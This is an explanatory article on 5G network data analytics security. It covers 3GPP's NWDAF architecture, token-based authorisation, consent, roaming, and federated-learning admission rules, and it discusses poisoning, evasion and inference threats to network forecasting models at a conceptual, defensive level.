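# Securing data and machine learning in 5G: standards and research

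## How 5G networks learn from data, and how that can be attacked

5G is the fifth generation of mobile phone networks. 3GPP, a partnership of standards bodies, publishes its specifications in dated packages called Releases, and 5G began with Release 15. A 5G network continuously records which cell serves each phone, how much traffic each connection carries, and which machines are close to their limits. Operators can train machine learning models on these records and use the predictions to manage the network. An attacker who corrupts the data or the models can then influence how the network runs, and one who reads them can learn a good deal about the operator and its customers.

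Many operators have done little with the data they collect. *Towards Network Data Analytics in 5G Systems and Beyond* (2025) describes them as selling plain connectivity and leaving the added value to the companies whose applications run over the network. 3GPP responded by adding a component to the core network dedicated to analysing data, the Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF). Machine learning was introduced to the NWDAF gradually. *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced* (Taksande, Kiran and colleagues, 2025) dates its separate training part to Release 17 and joint training with outside application servers to Release 19.

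### The parts of the network

3GPP calls a phone, or any other device that connects to the network, user equipment (UE). The UE exchanges radio signals with a base station, and the base stations together make up the radio network. *Examining Machine Learning for 5G and Beyond through an Adversarial Lens* (Usama, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) explains that an operator can split a base station into units and put them in different places. Operators can also put small "edge" data centres near the cells for applications that need very short delays.

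The core is the software behind the radio network that registers devices, sets up their connections and keeps the subscriber records. Its components, called network functions (NFs), offer services to one another over standard interfaces. The Access and Mobility Management Function (AMF) keeps track of where each device is. The Session Management Function (SMF) opens and closes data sessions, and the User Plane Function (UPF) carries the traffic itself. An application function (AF) is an application server that works with the core. If the operator does not trust it, its requests go through a gateway, the Network Exposure Function (NEF).

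The functions that handle data and models have these roles in the Release 19 text of 3GPP's *Architecture enhancements for 5G System (5GS) to support network data analytics services* (2024):

- The NWDAF collects data and produces statistics about the past or predictions about the future. It has two logical parts. The Model Training Logical Function (MTLF) trains models and the Analytics Logical Function (AnLF) runs them. A given NWDAF may contain either part or both.
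- The Data Collection Coordination Function (DCCF) fetches data once on behalf of several consumers, so that the AMF, say, does not have to send the same report five times.
- The Analytics Data Repository Function (ADRF) stores collected data, finished analytics and trained models.
- The Network Repository Function (NRF) is the register in which the other functions enter what they offer. It also issues access tokens, signed and time-limited statements that one function may use a named service of another.

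Each type of analytics, such as slice load or abnormal device behaviour, has an Analytics ID, which functions use to look for a model or a prediction.

A note in the Release 20 text of 3GPP's *Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF)* excludes from its scope anything an NWDAF does beyond supporting its standard service interface. The vendor therefore chooses the learning algorithm, and much of the model's resistance to bad data depends on that choice.

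### One prediction, from measurement to action

Suppose an operator runs one NWDAF for the north of a country and another for the south, and an independent navigation company runs an application server that holds the routes its customers have looked up. All of this data can help predict where devices will move in the next hour, so the operator can prepare capacity in the cells that are about to fill. Privacy law or company policy may stop the parties from pooling their raw data. For such cases, 3GPP has adopted federated learning, in which the parties exchange model updates or intermediate results instead. Learning between the two NWDAFs would be horizontal, because they hold the same features (the sequence of cells a device has passed through) for different users. Learning with the navigation company would be vertical, because the company holds different features for some of the same users.

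The northern NWDAF's MTLF needs a history of movements, which the AMF has. The MTLF sends its request to the DCCF, which compares it with the subscriptions already running. If another consumer is receiving the same location reports, the DCCF passes on copies to the MTLF or widens the existing subscription. Otherwise, it opens a new one. 3GPP's *UE related analytics* allows the MTLF to sample only some devices or periods, depending on the accuracy it needs, and warns that requests for a device's current location add signalling load to the radio network. Management systems and AFs can also supply data. The DCCF can also send a copy to the ADRF, which checks a requester's authorisation before releasing data.

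Once the MTLF has a trained model, it registers the matching Analytics ID in the NRF. It can also register the areas the model covers and an interoperability indicator, which lists the vendors whose equipment may retrieve its models. An AnLF that needs a mobility model finds a suitable MTLF through the NRF or its local configuration and subscribes to it. Under 3GPP's *Procedure for ML Model Provisioning*, the MTLF then determines whether an existing model is suitable or needs more training. It replies with the address of a model file and, optionally, the period and area for which the model is valid. If the MTLF later retrains the model, it sends a new notification.

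The AnLF fetches the file and runs the model on recent movements to produce a forecast, a step called inference. Other functions can request a single forecast or subscribe to a stream of them. Under 3GPP's *UE Mobility Analytics*, an untrusted AF sends its request through the NEF, so the navigation company can receive forecasts as well as supply data.

The recipient decides how to use the forecast. The AMF can add it to what 3GPP calls a *Mobility Pattern*, a profile that the AMF uses to optimise how it handles a device's movement. The operator's management system can prepare capacity around the stadium before the match ends. 3GPP measures the quality of the predictions as the share that are correct, but acting on a prediction can distort this measure. If the network reroutes traffic to avoid predicted congestion, the congestion does not occur and the forecast looks wrong. A recipient may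 therefore report that it has acted on the analytics, since its action may have changed the outcome.

Shafiei Ardestani, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Towards NWDAF-enabled Analytics and Closed-Loop Automation in 5G Networks*, built the whole chain on open-source 5G cores to analyse abnormal behaviour rather than movement. The UPF in their system sends traffic reports at a fixed interval, such as every second. The NWDAF stores them, and an analysis engine inside it obtains the address of a model and checks the reports for suspicious devices. The SMF, which they extended for this purpose, periodically checks the findings and ends the data session of any device flagged as suspicious. Of the six earlier prototypes they compare with their own, only one acted on its analytics, and it ran on a 4G core. The fully automatic loop is therefore still rather new, even in laboratories. It also makes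 errors more serious, because a wrong output from the model now disconnects a user without human review.

Learning also takes place nearer the antennas. O-RAN is an open design for the radio network in which RAN intelligent controllers (RICs) host separate control programs. Programs that act in near-real time are called xApps, and slower ones are called rApps. In the mobility example, an rApp might use the hourly forecast to plan capacity across a district, while an xApp shifts load between neighbouring cells as the crowd arrives. As in the core, data comes in, a model produces an output and a control action follows, but here the program that acts may come from a different company than the controller it runs on.

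### How a study becomes a requirement

The type of 3GPP document that contains a proposed defence determines whether it is binding. 3GPP begins a new topic with a study item, which, according to its *Choice of deliverables*, produces a technical report (TR) that records the study and is not binding. A work item produces or amends technical specifications (TS), which contain the requirements that equipment must meet. A new feature typically needs at least three specifications, one each for what the service must do, the architecture and the protocols. Working groups can study and improve a proposal, but the plenary above them decides whether to launch the work, according to School of Specs' *How a 3GPP document is made*.

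3GPP's SA3 working group handles security. Its Release 19 study of machine learning in the core network, TR 33.784, adopted the assumptions of a parallel architecture study and then set out key issues, each describing a security problem with its threats, candidate solutions and, eventually, a conclusion. The first key issue listed in a draft concerned models moving between the NWDAF and the function that computes device locations. The draft of 3GPP's *TR 33.784* (2024) also contains several competing solutions for deciding who may take part in joint training with outside parties, each with its own evaluation. A mechanism described in such a report is only a candidate. An SA3 work item followed the study, and Taksande and colleagues report that the authorisation procedures for vertical learning are now in TS 33.501, the general 5G security specification.

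In a specification, "shall" marks a requirement and "may" a permission. For example, an MTLF with a trained model *shall* include its Analytics IDs when it registers. An NWDAF that has identified abnormally behaving devices *may* delete their data and train a new model without it. This deletion defends against bad data, but a vendor can comply without implementing it.

Specifications also keep changing after their Release has a number. A December 2024 working version of the analytics architecture still had open editor's notes, including one on how to monitor the accuracy of a vertically trained model. ETSI's *Network Data Analytics signalling flows* (2026), the European edition of a related protocol document, had reached version 19.7.0 by July 2026. In 3GPP's numbering, the middle digit goes up with each round of substantive changes.

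### Attacks on the mobility forecast

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, sorts attacks on predictive models into poisoning, evasion and privacy attacks. All three apply naturally to the mobility example.

Poisoning means corrupting the training data or the model updates so that the trained model makes mistakes. Someone who controls a few hundred devices could drive them past a quiet business park every Friday evening for two months. The AMF would report these movements correctly, with no forged messages involved, and the MTLF would train a model that predicts a crowd there every week. The operator would then reserve capacity there, leaving less for other areas. An intruder in the southern NWDAF could get the same result without moving any devices, by sending a doctored model update to the northern one during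 joint training.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The forecasting model might be accurate in every test the operator runs, but predict an empty district whenever a device passes through four particular cells in a particular order. Accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor because only the attacker knows the trigger.

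Evasion alters a model's input, but not the model itself, so that the output is wrong. Usama and colleagues give the usual formal definition. Let *f* be a trained classifier, *x* a genuine input and *t* the output the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the smallest change δ such that *f*(*x* + δ) = *t*, and submits *x* + δ in place of *x*. Keeping δ small makes the altered input hard to notice. In the example, a device could switch back and forth between two neighbouring cells a few times before it sets off, just enough for the model to place it on the wrong road. Because the attacker cannot write arbitrary values into the AMF's records, the change has to be one that a real device can produce by moving or sending signals. This makes the problem harder than altering the pixels of a picture.

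Model extraction is copying a model by querying it and training another model on its answers. A navigation company that pays for forecasts could request them for thousands of combinations of place and time, train its own model on the results and stop paying. An attacker could also use the copy to test evasion attacks, which are inputs designed to fool a model, before trying them on the original.

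In an inference attack, the attacker works out facts about the training data from a model's outputs, parameters or updates. The name is confusing because "inference" ordinarily means running a model. The navigation company might use the intermediate results of joint training, or unusually confident forecasts about one device, to deduce that a certain customer was in the operator's records or that she spends every Tuesday at a clinic.

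### Where the attacker stands

An attack that is easy from one place in the network can be impossible from another. *Machine Learning Threatens 5G Security* (Suomalainen, Juhola and colleagues, 2020) describes the routes an attacker can take to reach machine learning in a 5G network: over the air, through a device, through a compromised component, or through a supplier. A partner in joint training should be counted as a separate route.

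A hostile device gives an attacker the least access and costs the least to obtain. It can poison data or attempt evasion through the way it moves, transmits and reports, without access to the model. An attacker with a radio transmitter is in a similar position. Suomalainen and colleagues note that some broadcast messages from base stations carry no authentication, so a rogue base station could feed false readings to a network that configures itself. They add that integrity protection for user traffic, new in 5G, was not mandatory, so an attacker could tamper with application data on its way from the device.

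An attacker who compromises a network function is inside the network. Control of the DCCF would let them alter the training data of every consumer it serves, and control of the ADRF would let them steal or replace the stored models. Employees who misuse legitimate access are also insider threats. The survey predicted that the exposure would grow as cells became smaller and functions moved towards the edge, because equipment in a street cabinet has less physical protection than equipment in a data centre.

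A malicious supplier can attack a network before the operator has switched anything on, by shipping a model with a backdoor or a data collector that reports false data. An honest supplier may unknowingly ship the same compromised products if intruders have broken into its development systems.

The curious partner follows the agreed procedure and sends honest contributions, but tries to learn more than it should from what comes back. In the example, this is the navigation company, whose natural attacks are extraction and inference. Partners can also be dishonest. Suomalainen and colleagues observe that federated learning makes it easier for a dishonest participant to slip a backdoor into the shared model, because it hides each party's training data from the others. The partner's position has become more important since their paper, because Release 19 lets outside application servers train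 together with an NWDAF.

How much an attacker knows about a model depends largely on the attacker's position. In a white-box attack the attacker knows the model fully, in a grey-box attack partly, and in a black-box attack at most its inputs and outputs. Outsiders face several obstacles: commercial network software is hard to obtain, most of the learning happens out of their sight, and experimenting on the live network gives them little feedback and risks discovery. However, an attacker can train a substitute model for the same task and use it to develop deceptive inputs, since inputs that fool one model often fool another.

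Usama and colleagues attacked a radio link whose transmitter and receiver were both neural networks. They treated the link as unknown and applied 200 disturbances that had worked against another such link. The receiver's accuracy fell from 95% to nearly 80% during the attack and recovered afterwards, which shows that keeping a model secret is not enough by itself to protect it. However, the two links shared the same basic architecture, which a real outsider could not count on, and the experiment tested radio signals rather than core analytics.

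### The state of the defences in 2020

The survey by Suomalainen and colleagues at Finland's VTT research centre and Nokia is a good baseline because it covered the whole network, while most studies examined one algorithm at a time. It reviewed 21 proposed uses of machine learning in 5G and sorted what could go wrong into five threats. The examples in the table apply these threats to the mobility forecast.

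| Threat | Meaning in the survey | In the mobility example |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Misconfiguration, congestion or overload makes services unavailable | Capacity goes to the business park while the stadium's cells collapse |
| Denial of detection | The model raises no signal about an event, attack or failure | Thousands of hijacked devices converge on one area and the forecast stays normal |
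| Unfair use of resources | An attacker steals service or pushes costs onto others | Invented crowds keep spare capacity near the attacker's own customers |
| Leak of company secrets | Business information of the operator or its corporate customers gets out | A competitor learns which sites are near their limit |
| Leak of personal data | Sensitive data about users, or inferred from their behaviour, gets out | A partner learns where a named person sleeps |

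One attack can have several of these consequences. Poisoning may cause an outage, or it may keep a detector from catching a different intrusion, which then succeeds. According to the survey, attacks on learning would probably serve mostly to enable other attacks in this way.

It grouped the defences into five families as well. Algorithm robustness makes the model harder to fool, for instance by including malicious samples in its training or by removing inputs that contribute nothing. Reactive defences monitor the inputs for suspicious entries and the model for a gradual loss of accuracy. Platform protection covers the machines and the people, with locked rooms, access control, verified start-up of software and logs of who used what. Communication security authenticates and encrypts data in transit. Privacy-preserving techniques include computing on encrypted data, adding noise to results,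 and federated learning.

The families of defence address different attacks, as the Friday-evening convoy shows. Encryption and authentication would not catch it, because the location reports did come from the real AMF. Platform protection would not detect it either. Only a defence that examines the data or hardens the model might catch it. But hardening a model does not stop an intruder from downloading it from the repository. The survey concluded that a single layer was unlikely to suffice and called for research on which combinations work and what resources they require.

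Its main finding was that few of the defences had been adapted to 5G. Other fields, such as image recognition, had methods for making models robust, but the survey found little work that fitted them to the data flows and constraints of a mobile network, and its table of solutions listed few 5G references. It did find some exceptions, although they were limited to particular uses: researchers had applied adversarial training, which trains a model on malicious samples, to self-organising networks, and others had built federated learning into the NWDAF. The survey found no assurance specifications for certifying machine learning products. The lack of published work is only indirect evidence of a lack of defences, because vendors may have built some without publishing them. The survey also dates from October 2020, when the standard did not yet define a separate training function for the NWDAF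 and SA3's Release 19 study of joint training was still years away.

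## Protecting the data that networks collect

To train its mobility model, the northern NWDAF needs location records from the AMF. An intruder might try to read or change those records in transit, or pose as an NWDAF to request them. 3GPP's *Security architecture and procedures for 5G system* (2026), usually called TS 33.501, has a binding annex on network automation with rules against all three attacks. Most of these rules reuse the security that every core function already has. The annex's additions mainly cover data that passes through an intermediary or leaves the operator's network.

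### A direct request to the AMF

The NWDAF and the AMF first connect using mutual TLS, in which each presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. Websites normally use TLS less strictly, with only the server proving its identity. Once connected, the two functions encrypt everything they send and add check values that let the receiver detect altered or replayed messages. 3GPP requires every network function to support mutual TLS, and operators must use it within their own networks unless they protect the links by other means.

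A valid certificate shows the AMF that the caller is a real NWDAF. To receive location reports, the NWDAF also needs an access token. It requests one from the NRF, giving its own identity, the type of function it needs to reach and the service it needs to use. The NRF checks the request against the AMF's registered profile. A profile can list which types of function, or which individual instances, may perform each operation, according to 3GPP's *Study on security aspects of enablers for network automation* (2023). If the NWDAF qualifies, the NRF signs a token and returns it.

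The token contains statements, called claims, that specify the NRF that issued it, the function that may use it (the subject), the function or type of function that should accept it, the services it covers and the time it expires. The NWDAF attaches the token to its request. The AMF verifies the NRF's signature and the claims before it sends the data. A function also needs a token to read the NWDAF's analytics, including its forecasts.

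These checks stop an intruder who has plugged a laptop into the operator's network, and they limit the damage if someone takes over a function that does not need location data. But they are coarse. 3GPP notes that authorisation in the core works at the level of services, resources or operations. A token for location reports does not by itself confine the NWDAF to devices near the stadium, so an intruder who controls the NWDAF could ask for the movements of one person.

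### Requests through the DCCF

When the DCCF collects data for several consumers, the AMF deals with an intermediary. If it checked only the DCCF, a function could use the DCCF to obtain data that the AMF would refuse to give it directly. 3GPP therefore makes the identity of the real consumer travel with the request:

1. The NWDAF obtains a token from the NRF for the DCCF's service.
2. It sends the DCCF its request, the token and a client credentials assertion, which is a statement of its own identity that it signs itself.
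3. The DCCF verifies the token and works out which function has the data, unless the NWDAF has already specified one. Here it is the AMF.
4. The DCCF asks the NRF for another token, this time for the AMF's service. It identifies itself, the AMF and the NWDAF, and includes the NWDAF's assertion.
5. The NRF authenticates both the DCCF and the NWDAF. It checks that each may use the AMF's service and that the DCCF may ask on the NWDAF's behalf. It then issues a token with the DCCF as its subject and the NWDAF in an additional claim.
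6. The DCCF presents this token and the assertion to the AMF, which checks that the identity in the assertion matches the additional claim.
7. The AMF sends the location reports to the DCCF, which forwards them to the NWDAF.

The comparison in step 6 prevents the DCCF from inventing a consumer or attaching one function's name to another's request. It also applies when a second NWDAF wants reports that the DCCF is already receiving. The DCCF could copy the reports, but the AMF must still authenticate the second NWDAF and verify a token for it before the DCCF may add it to the subscription.

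In 3GPP's August 2023 draft, *Security aspects of enablers for Network Automation for 5G* (2023), the token's subject was the NWDAF and the DCCF appeared in the additional claim. The current text swaps them, so the subject is now the function that presents the token. The change matters most in networks that still run Release 16 equipment, which does not handle the additional claim. A Release 16 NRF would have checked only the NWDAF under the draft but now checks only the DCCF, which must then check whether the NWDAF may have the data. A Release 16 AMF also checks only the DCCF. An intruder who takes over the DCCF in such a network can collect data in anyone's name.

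Large volumes of data can instead go through a Messaging Framework Adaptor Function (MFAF), which distributes messages to many recipients. The DCCF obtains another token to configure the MFAF, and the AMF then sends its reports to the MFAF. 3GPP requires encryption, integrity protection and replay protection along this path.

However, TLS protects only one connection at a time. The AMF encrypts the reports for the DCCF, which decrypts them and encrypts them again for the NWDAF. The AMF does not sign the reports for the NWDAF. A compromised DCCF could therefore change the cell numbers, and the NWDAF would receive the altered reports over a correctly protected connection.

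### User consent

Tokens determine which functions may receive the data, but collecting it may also require consent from the customers whose movements it describes. The operator stores each customer's consent with the rest of their subscription record in the Unified Data Management function (UDM). Consent is specific to a purpose, so a customer can allow analytics but refuse model training. Local law and the operator's policy determine whether consent must be checked. If so, the function responsible for checking, called the enforcement point, looks up the consent in the UDM before it collects any data. For analytics, the enforcement point is normally the NWDAF.

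A customer can also withdraw consent. 3GPP requires functions that process her data to stop collecting and processing it once they learn of the withdrawal. They may delete the data, quarantine it or keep it for a time, depending on local policy and law. These rules apply to the data, not to models already trained on it. If the MTLF trained its mobility model on her movements in February and she withdraws consent in March, the model still contains whatever it learned from her.

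Consent is harder to manage when the customer is abroad, because two operators and possibly two legal systems are involved. 3GPP makes the NWDAF the enforcement point for consent if local regulations permit it, for example when both networks are subject to the same rules. The operators decide whether the home or the visited network's NWDAF checks for consent.

### Roaming

A foreign football fan at the stadium uses the local operator's network but subscribes to an operator at home. The home operator may want analytics about how the visited network serves her, and the visited operator may want to know how she usually moves. Each would give information about its customers and equipment to another company, often a competitor's partner. 3GPP studied this exchange as key issue 1 and chose a division of labour that it later included in TS 33.501.

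Tokens restrict which services a foreign operator can reach. The operator's NWDAF may use only the services designed for roaming, at an NWDAF that serves as the entry point. It requests a token from the NRF in its own network, which forwards the request to the NRF in the other network. The token can also list the Analytics IDs that the foreign operator may request, or the entry NWDAF can hold each operator's list instead. If the list is in the token, the foreign NWDAF can request another item on it without a new token, but someone must maintain the list in the NRF.

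The entry NWDAF controls what leaves the network. It verifies the token, identifies the foreign operator and checks that the operator is allowed to receive the requested analytics. It then applies the policy for that operator, which may require removing identities, coarsening the results or withholding some of them. The results travel over the N32 interface between the two networks. 3GPP's *Overview of security architecture* explains that a Security Edge Protection Proxy (SEPP) in each network enforces security on this interface. N32 provides encryption, integrity protection and replay protection.

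3GPP leaves the method of anonymisation to implementers. One operator might replace each subscriber's identity with a random number but keep the full sequence of cells she passed through, while another might release only hourly counts per district. Both could comply, although the sequence of cells may reveal where a subscriber lives and works, and therefore who she is. According to the study, a recipient may also be unable to combine data from several operators if each has processed it differently. One candidate solution was secure multi-party computation, in which the operators compute a joint result without revealing their inputs, but 3GPP left it out of its conclusion. The conclusion also omits encryption of sensitive data in storage, which the study had listed as a potential requirement.

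### Problems left without requirements

3GPP examined three other problems in the same study and wrote no requirements for any of them.

Key issue 4 concerned network functions that misbehave after the network has admitted them. The NRF issues a token to a function that it trusts at that moment. If someone later misconfigures the function or its internal data becomes corrupt, "the assumption of trust on that NF becomes invalid", according to the study. Warning signs might include repeated attempts to use forbidden services, unusual use of computing power or a flood of messages to another function.

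In one proposed solution, the NWDAF would collect security logs showing who requested which service, whether the token was valid and how many requests arrived at once. It would combine these logs with load figures from the NRF and resource usage from the management system. It would then list suspect functions, rate the severity of each case and indicate whether it looked like an attack or an unintentional error.

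3GPP found several weaknesses in this proposal. The interface that functions use to report events handles events about devices, not security logs. Collecting the logs through the management system would create another risk by exposing them there first. There was also no evidence of how accurate the detection would be or how many false alarms it would raise, so an administrator might act against a healthy function. The study concluded that no normative work would follow but gave no reason, so these objections are the closest available explanation. The problem had already been delayed once, as the study took over detection topics that Release 17 had run out of time to address.

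Key issue 6, on detecting cyberattacks, ended the same way. The NWDAF already has analytics for abnormal device behaviour, such as unexpected locations or rapid switching between neighbouring cells. The proposal would have extended these to cover malformed messages, requests above configured limits and repeated authentication failures. Its evaluation also criticised the lack of evidence on precision and false alarms, and the conclusion again gives no reason for the outcome. Such evidence is difficult to provide in a standard because error rates depend on the detection algorithm, which 3GPP leaves to vendors and operators. The proposal defines only the inputs and outputs, so measuring error rates would require testing particular products.

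3GPP did explain why it did no normative work in Release 18 on key issue 5, which concerned private information in user traffic. An NWDAF can help identify which application produced a stream of packets, but the packets may reveal things about the user, so the study suggested masking or otherwise protecting them before analysis. In the only proposed solution, the application's provider would list the types of data that the NWDAF should not receive, and the UPF and the NWDAF would both check the list before collecting anything. The operator would have no control of its own over access to the data. 3GPP cited the narrowness of this solution as its reason, but that criticism does not reduce the risk of a leak.

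### Data from devices and applications

Data from a phone can reach the NWDAF by several routes. The phone sends its signal measurements to the base station as signalling, which has its own integrity protection. An app on the phone sends data to its server as ordinary user traffic, and the server, acting as an AF, can pass it on. The operator's own AFs follow the rules for core functions. The NEF authenticates outside AFs, protects their connections and authorises their requests.

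These rules cover the route from the AF to the NWDAF. For each session, the SMF sets a policy that determines how user traffic is protected between the phone and the base station. The policy has separate settings for encryption and integrity protection, each of which can be "Required", "Preferred" or "Not needed". With "Preferred", the radio network decides. Integrity protection is still optional, as it was in 2020, because the 3GPP text of 2026 still allows "Not needed". When a service sends the same data over two paths for reliability, 3GPP requires both paths to have the same protection so that an attacker cannot pick the weaker one.

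An attacker can alter encrypted data that lacks integrity protection. The 5G ciphers combine a message with a secret stream of bits, one bit at a time. An attacker who relays the radio signal can therefore flip a bit in the decrypted message by flipping the same bit in the encrypted one, without being able to read the message or the secret stream. TLS between the app and its server would expose the change. 3GPP recommends this kind of additional protection for the look-ups that turn website names into addresses when the network cannot protect the integrity of user traffic. A cheap sensor that sends its readings without TLS lacks this additional protection.

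Models in the radio network also depend on what devices report. IETF's *AI/ML security privacy implications* (2025), an Internet draft, lists three uses for these models. In channel feedback, they can compress a device's description of how the radio signal reaches it. In beam management, they predict which direction the antenna should favour. In positioning, they estimate a device's location from the signals it receives or sends. 3GPP (2024) included positioning in the scope of its Release 19 security study, and TS 33.501 now has a clause on securing the data collected for positioning models in the Location Management Function, which computes device locations. However, securing the data does not reveal whether a device deliberately reported false measurements.

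### Giving network data to outside AI applications

Data also flows out of the core to applications that use machine learning for their own purposes. Taksande and colleagues give the example of a connected car with one model on board for emergency braking, another at the network's edge for planning routes and a third in the cloud for managing the battery. 3GPP's *AI/ML model transfer in 5GS* describes federated learning among phones, in which an application's server combines the phones' results. The server can plan the training better if the network provides what 3GPP calls assistance information, such as which phones are reachable and where congestion is likely.

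3GPP's *Study on Security and Privacy of AI/ML-based Services and Applications in 5G* (TR 33.898, 2023) looked at how to release assistance information safely. Its February 2023 draft warns that items that seem harmless on their own can reveal private information in combination. It also sorts the data by sensitivity. Analytics about service quality might reveal a subscriber's location, while load figures for network functions could help an attacker plan an overload attack. Signal strength, according to the draft, may have little or no effect on security. That seems to understate the risk given the warning about combinations, since signal strengths from several cells can help to locate a phone.

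Four of the draft's six proposed solutions rely on the existing authorisation methods, and two of those add a consent check. Another would store a privacy profile for each device, specifying which application may see which data, in how much detail and with what protection. The remaining solution would check consent for both collecting and sharing the data. It would also identify the individual application, because one server often runs several services and consent for one should not give the others access to the data.

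By then the working group had agreed that an outside AF needs authorisation, but not whether this required new rules. In April 2023, Huawei's *Update conclusion of KI#1* (2023) proposed using existing methods, either tokens or CAPIF, 3GPP's common framework for offering network services to outsiders. This would save considerable work, since operators need those methods anyway. It would settle which applications may request assistance information, but not how detailed that information should be, which the privacy profile was meant to settle. 3GPP placed the report under change control, its status for approved documents, in June 2023, according to its catalogue entry for the *Study on security and privacy of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-based services* (2022).

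### A hijacked phone with valid credentials

Suppose malware has taken over the phone of a customer in the northern region who has consented to model training. While she is at home on a Friday evening, the malware feeds false satellite positions to her navigation app, which reports a drive to the quiet business park. The navigation company passes the trip on to the NWDAF as training data.

| Control | What it establishes | Result for the false trip |
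|---|---|---|
| Authentication of the phone | The phone has a valid subscription | Passes, because the SIM card is genuine |
| Encryption and integrity protection | Nobody read or changed the report on the way | Passes, because the malware changed the position before the app sent it |
| Authentication of the AF | The data came from the navigation company | Passes, because it did |
| Access token | The parties may use the service | Passes, because the company has a contract |
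| User consent | The customer allows training on her data | Passes, because she agreed |

The NWDAF receives an authentic, unaltered report of a trip that never took place. Stronger encryption or a more detailed token would not prevent this, because the report was false before those controls applied to it.

A comparison with other data might help. The AMF has a record of the phone in its home cell all evening, and malware that controls only the apps cannot change that record. Base stations use a phone's own signal measurements to decide which cell should serve it, so malware that also controlled the phone's radio software might get the phone moved to a neighbouring cell, but not to one across town. None of the access procedures above includes such a comparison, so the operator or the NWDAF's vendor would have to add one.

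The comparison would not detect the Friday-evening convoy, because the AMF's records of those trips would match the navigation company's. Every record is authentic and true, but the movements of a few hundred devices that one person controls are poor evidence of what independent drivers will do.

Authentication makes both attacks more expensive. To put 500 false visitors into the AMF's records, an attacker needs 500 phones with valid subscriptions in the right place. Attacking through the navigation company may be cheaper, because the NEF authenticates the company and not its individual users. If the company lets one person open 500 accounts, the NWDAF may receive 500 invented drivers from a trusted partner. Their effect on the forecast depends on their share of the training data and on the learning algorithm. If the operator discovers the false trips, it can at least use the authentication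 to identify which company supplied them and stop using that company's data.

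## Deciding who may train a model together

If the navigation company sends the NWDAF invented trips as training data, the operator can at least examine them. With federated learning it can't, because the raw data stays with the company. 3GPP's security rules for joint training mainly set out who may start the training and whom they may recruit. Release 18 covers horizontal training between NWDAFs, and Release 19 adds vertical training with application servers.

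### Horizontal training between NWDAFs

Suppose the operator has added a third NWDAF, for the east of the country, and wants one mobility model for all regions. The northern NWDAF coordinates the training as the server, and the southern and eastern NWDAFs are its clients. An early Release 18 text, 3GPP's *Federated Learning among Multiple NWDAFs*, describes the procedure:

1. An AnLF requests a mobility model, and the server selects clients to help train it.
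2. The server asks each client to train and supplies a starting model.
3. Each client collects data from its own region and trains the model on it.
4. Each client returns its interim model information to the server.
5. The server aggregates these results into an updated global model.
6. The server reports the model's accuracy to the AnLF, either periodically or when it reaches an agreed level. The AnLF can accept the model as it is, and the server can then stop.
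7. Otherwise, the server sends the aggregated model to the clients for another round. Training ends after a maximum number of rounds or when the error falls below a threshold.

The procedure does not prescribe a formula for step 5. The usual choice is federated averaging, which weights each client by the amount of data it trained on. If client *k* has *n*ₖ training examples and returns the parameters *w*ₖ, and there are *K* clients, the new global parameters are

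The weighted average is *w* = (*n*₁*w*₁ + *n*₂*w*₂ + … + *n*ₖ*w*ₖ) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₖ), where *k* = *K* in the last terms.

For example, the southern NWDAF might train on 30,000 trips and return 0.8 for one parameter, while the eastern one trains on 10,000 trips and returns 0.4. The weights are 3/4 and 1/4, so the global value is 0.7, and both clients start the next round from that value. If each client takes one training step per round, the weighted average equals the result of taking that step on the pooled data. With more steps, the average only approximates the pooled result, and the approximation gets worse the more the regions differ.

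Isaksson and Norrman (2020) proposed federated learning for 5G in *Secure Federated Learning in 5G Mobile Networks*, before the standard included it. They did so because machine learning was leading operators to collect more data from network functions, which could put sensitive user information at greater risk.

### How a server gets permission to recruit clients

TR 33.738, 3GPP's Release 18 study of network automation, lists admission to joint training as key issue 2. An unauthorised server could exhaust a client's computing capacity by enrolling it in many training groups. It could also have the client train a model on sensitive data for someone with no right to it, or work out details of that data from the local models the client returns. A client that joined without the server's permission could damage or leak the shared model.

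3GPP's TS 33.501 now contains an authorisation procedure in which each client registers with the NRF, giving its vendor, its role as a client and the Analytics IDs it can help with. For each Analytics ID, the client also registers a list of the vendors it accepts, called the interoperability indicator. The server registers its vendor and role.

To train the mobility model with other NWDAFs, the northern NWDAF queries the NRF for available clients and requests an access token for the southern NWDAF. The NRF checks whether the northern NWDAF's vendor is on the southern NWDAF's list for mobility analytics. If it is, the NRF issues the token. Otherwise, it rejects the request. The northern NWDAF then sends the token and the Analytics ID to the southern NWDAF, which verifies the token and accepts, and training can begin.

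The study recommended that the server include the Analytics ID in its token request and that the NRF include it in the token, but TS 33.501 makes both optional. Without the ID, the southern NWDAF cannot determine from the token whether the NRF approved training for mobility or for something else.

Permission by vendor is also coarse. If the southern NWDAF accepts a vendor for mobility analytics, any NWDAF from that vendor that can act as a server may recruit it for that purpose. An intruder who takes over one of these servers gains the same permission. The southern NWDAF can apply stricter rules, such as accepting only the northern server, but 3GPP does not require this. The scheme also depends on the registered vendor being the real one. The candidate solution that proposed vendor lists assumed that the NRF could verify this and left the method to another study.

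Clients need no tokens. They cannot apply to join a group and take part only if a server selects them, so 3GPP treats selection as implicit authorisation. This keeps out uninvited clients without extra messages. However, the NRF only checks the server's vendor against the client's list, because the server registers no list of clients that it accepts. If an intruder controls the eastern NWDAF, that NWDAF's registration is still genuine, and the northern NWDAF can find and select it like any other.

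### The alternatives to vendor lists

3GPP considered four solutions, which differ mainly in how precisely a client can specify who may recruit it.

| Solution | How the client controls who recruits it | Drawback or open point in the study |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Lists individual servers for each Analytics ID, and the NRF shows the client only to them | The client must update its list when the operator adds a server |
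| 16 | Checks a token that identifies the training group, the model and the function that requested the training | Use of the group and model identifiers was not aligned with the architecture |
| 17 | Lists vendors for each Analytics ID | Permission applies to a vendor, not to an individual NWDAF |
| 18 | Lists permitted servers by type and identity for each Analytics ID | The client must update its list when the operator adds a server |

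The adopted procedure is closest to solution 17, except that it does not register each training group with the NRF. 3GPP did not explain its choice, but it may have wanted to avoid maintaining individual lists. With those, adding a server would mean changing the profile of every client meant to accept it. An operator with three NWDAFs could do that easily, but one with fifty might not keep the lists current.

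Solutions 15 and 18 would have protected better against a compromised server, because an intruder in an unlisted NWDAF could not have recruited the southern NWDAF, even if both came from the same vendor. Solution 15 would also have hidden the southern NWDAF from the intruder's searches.

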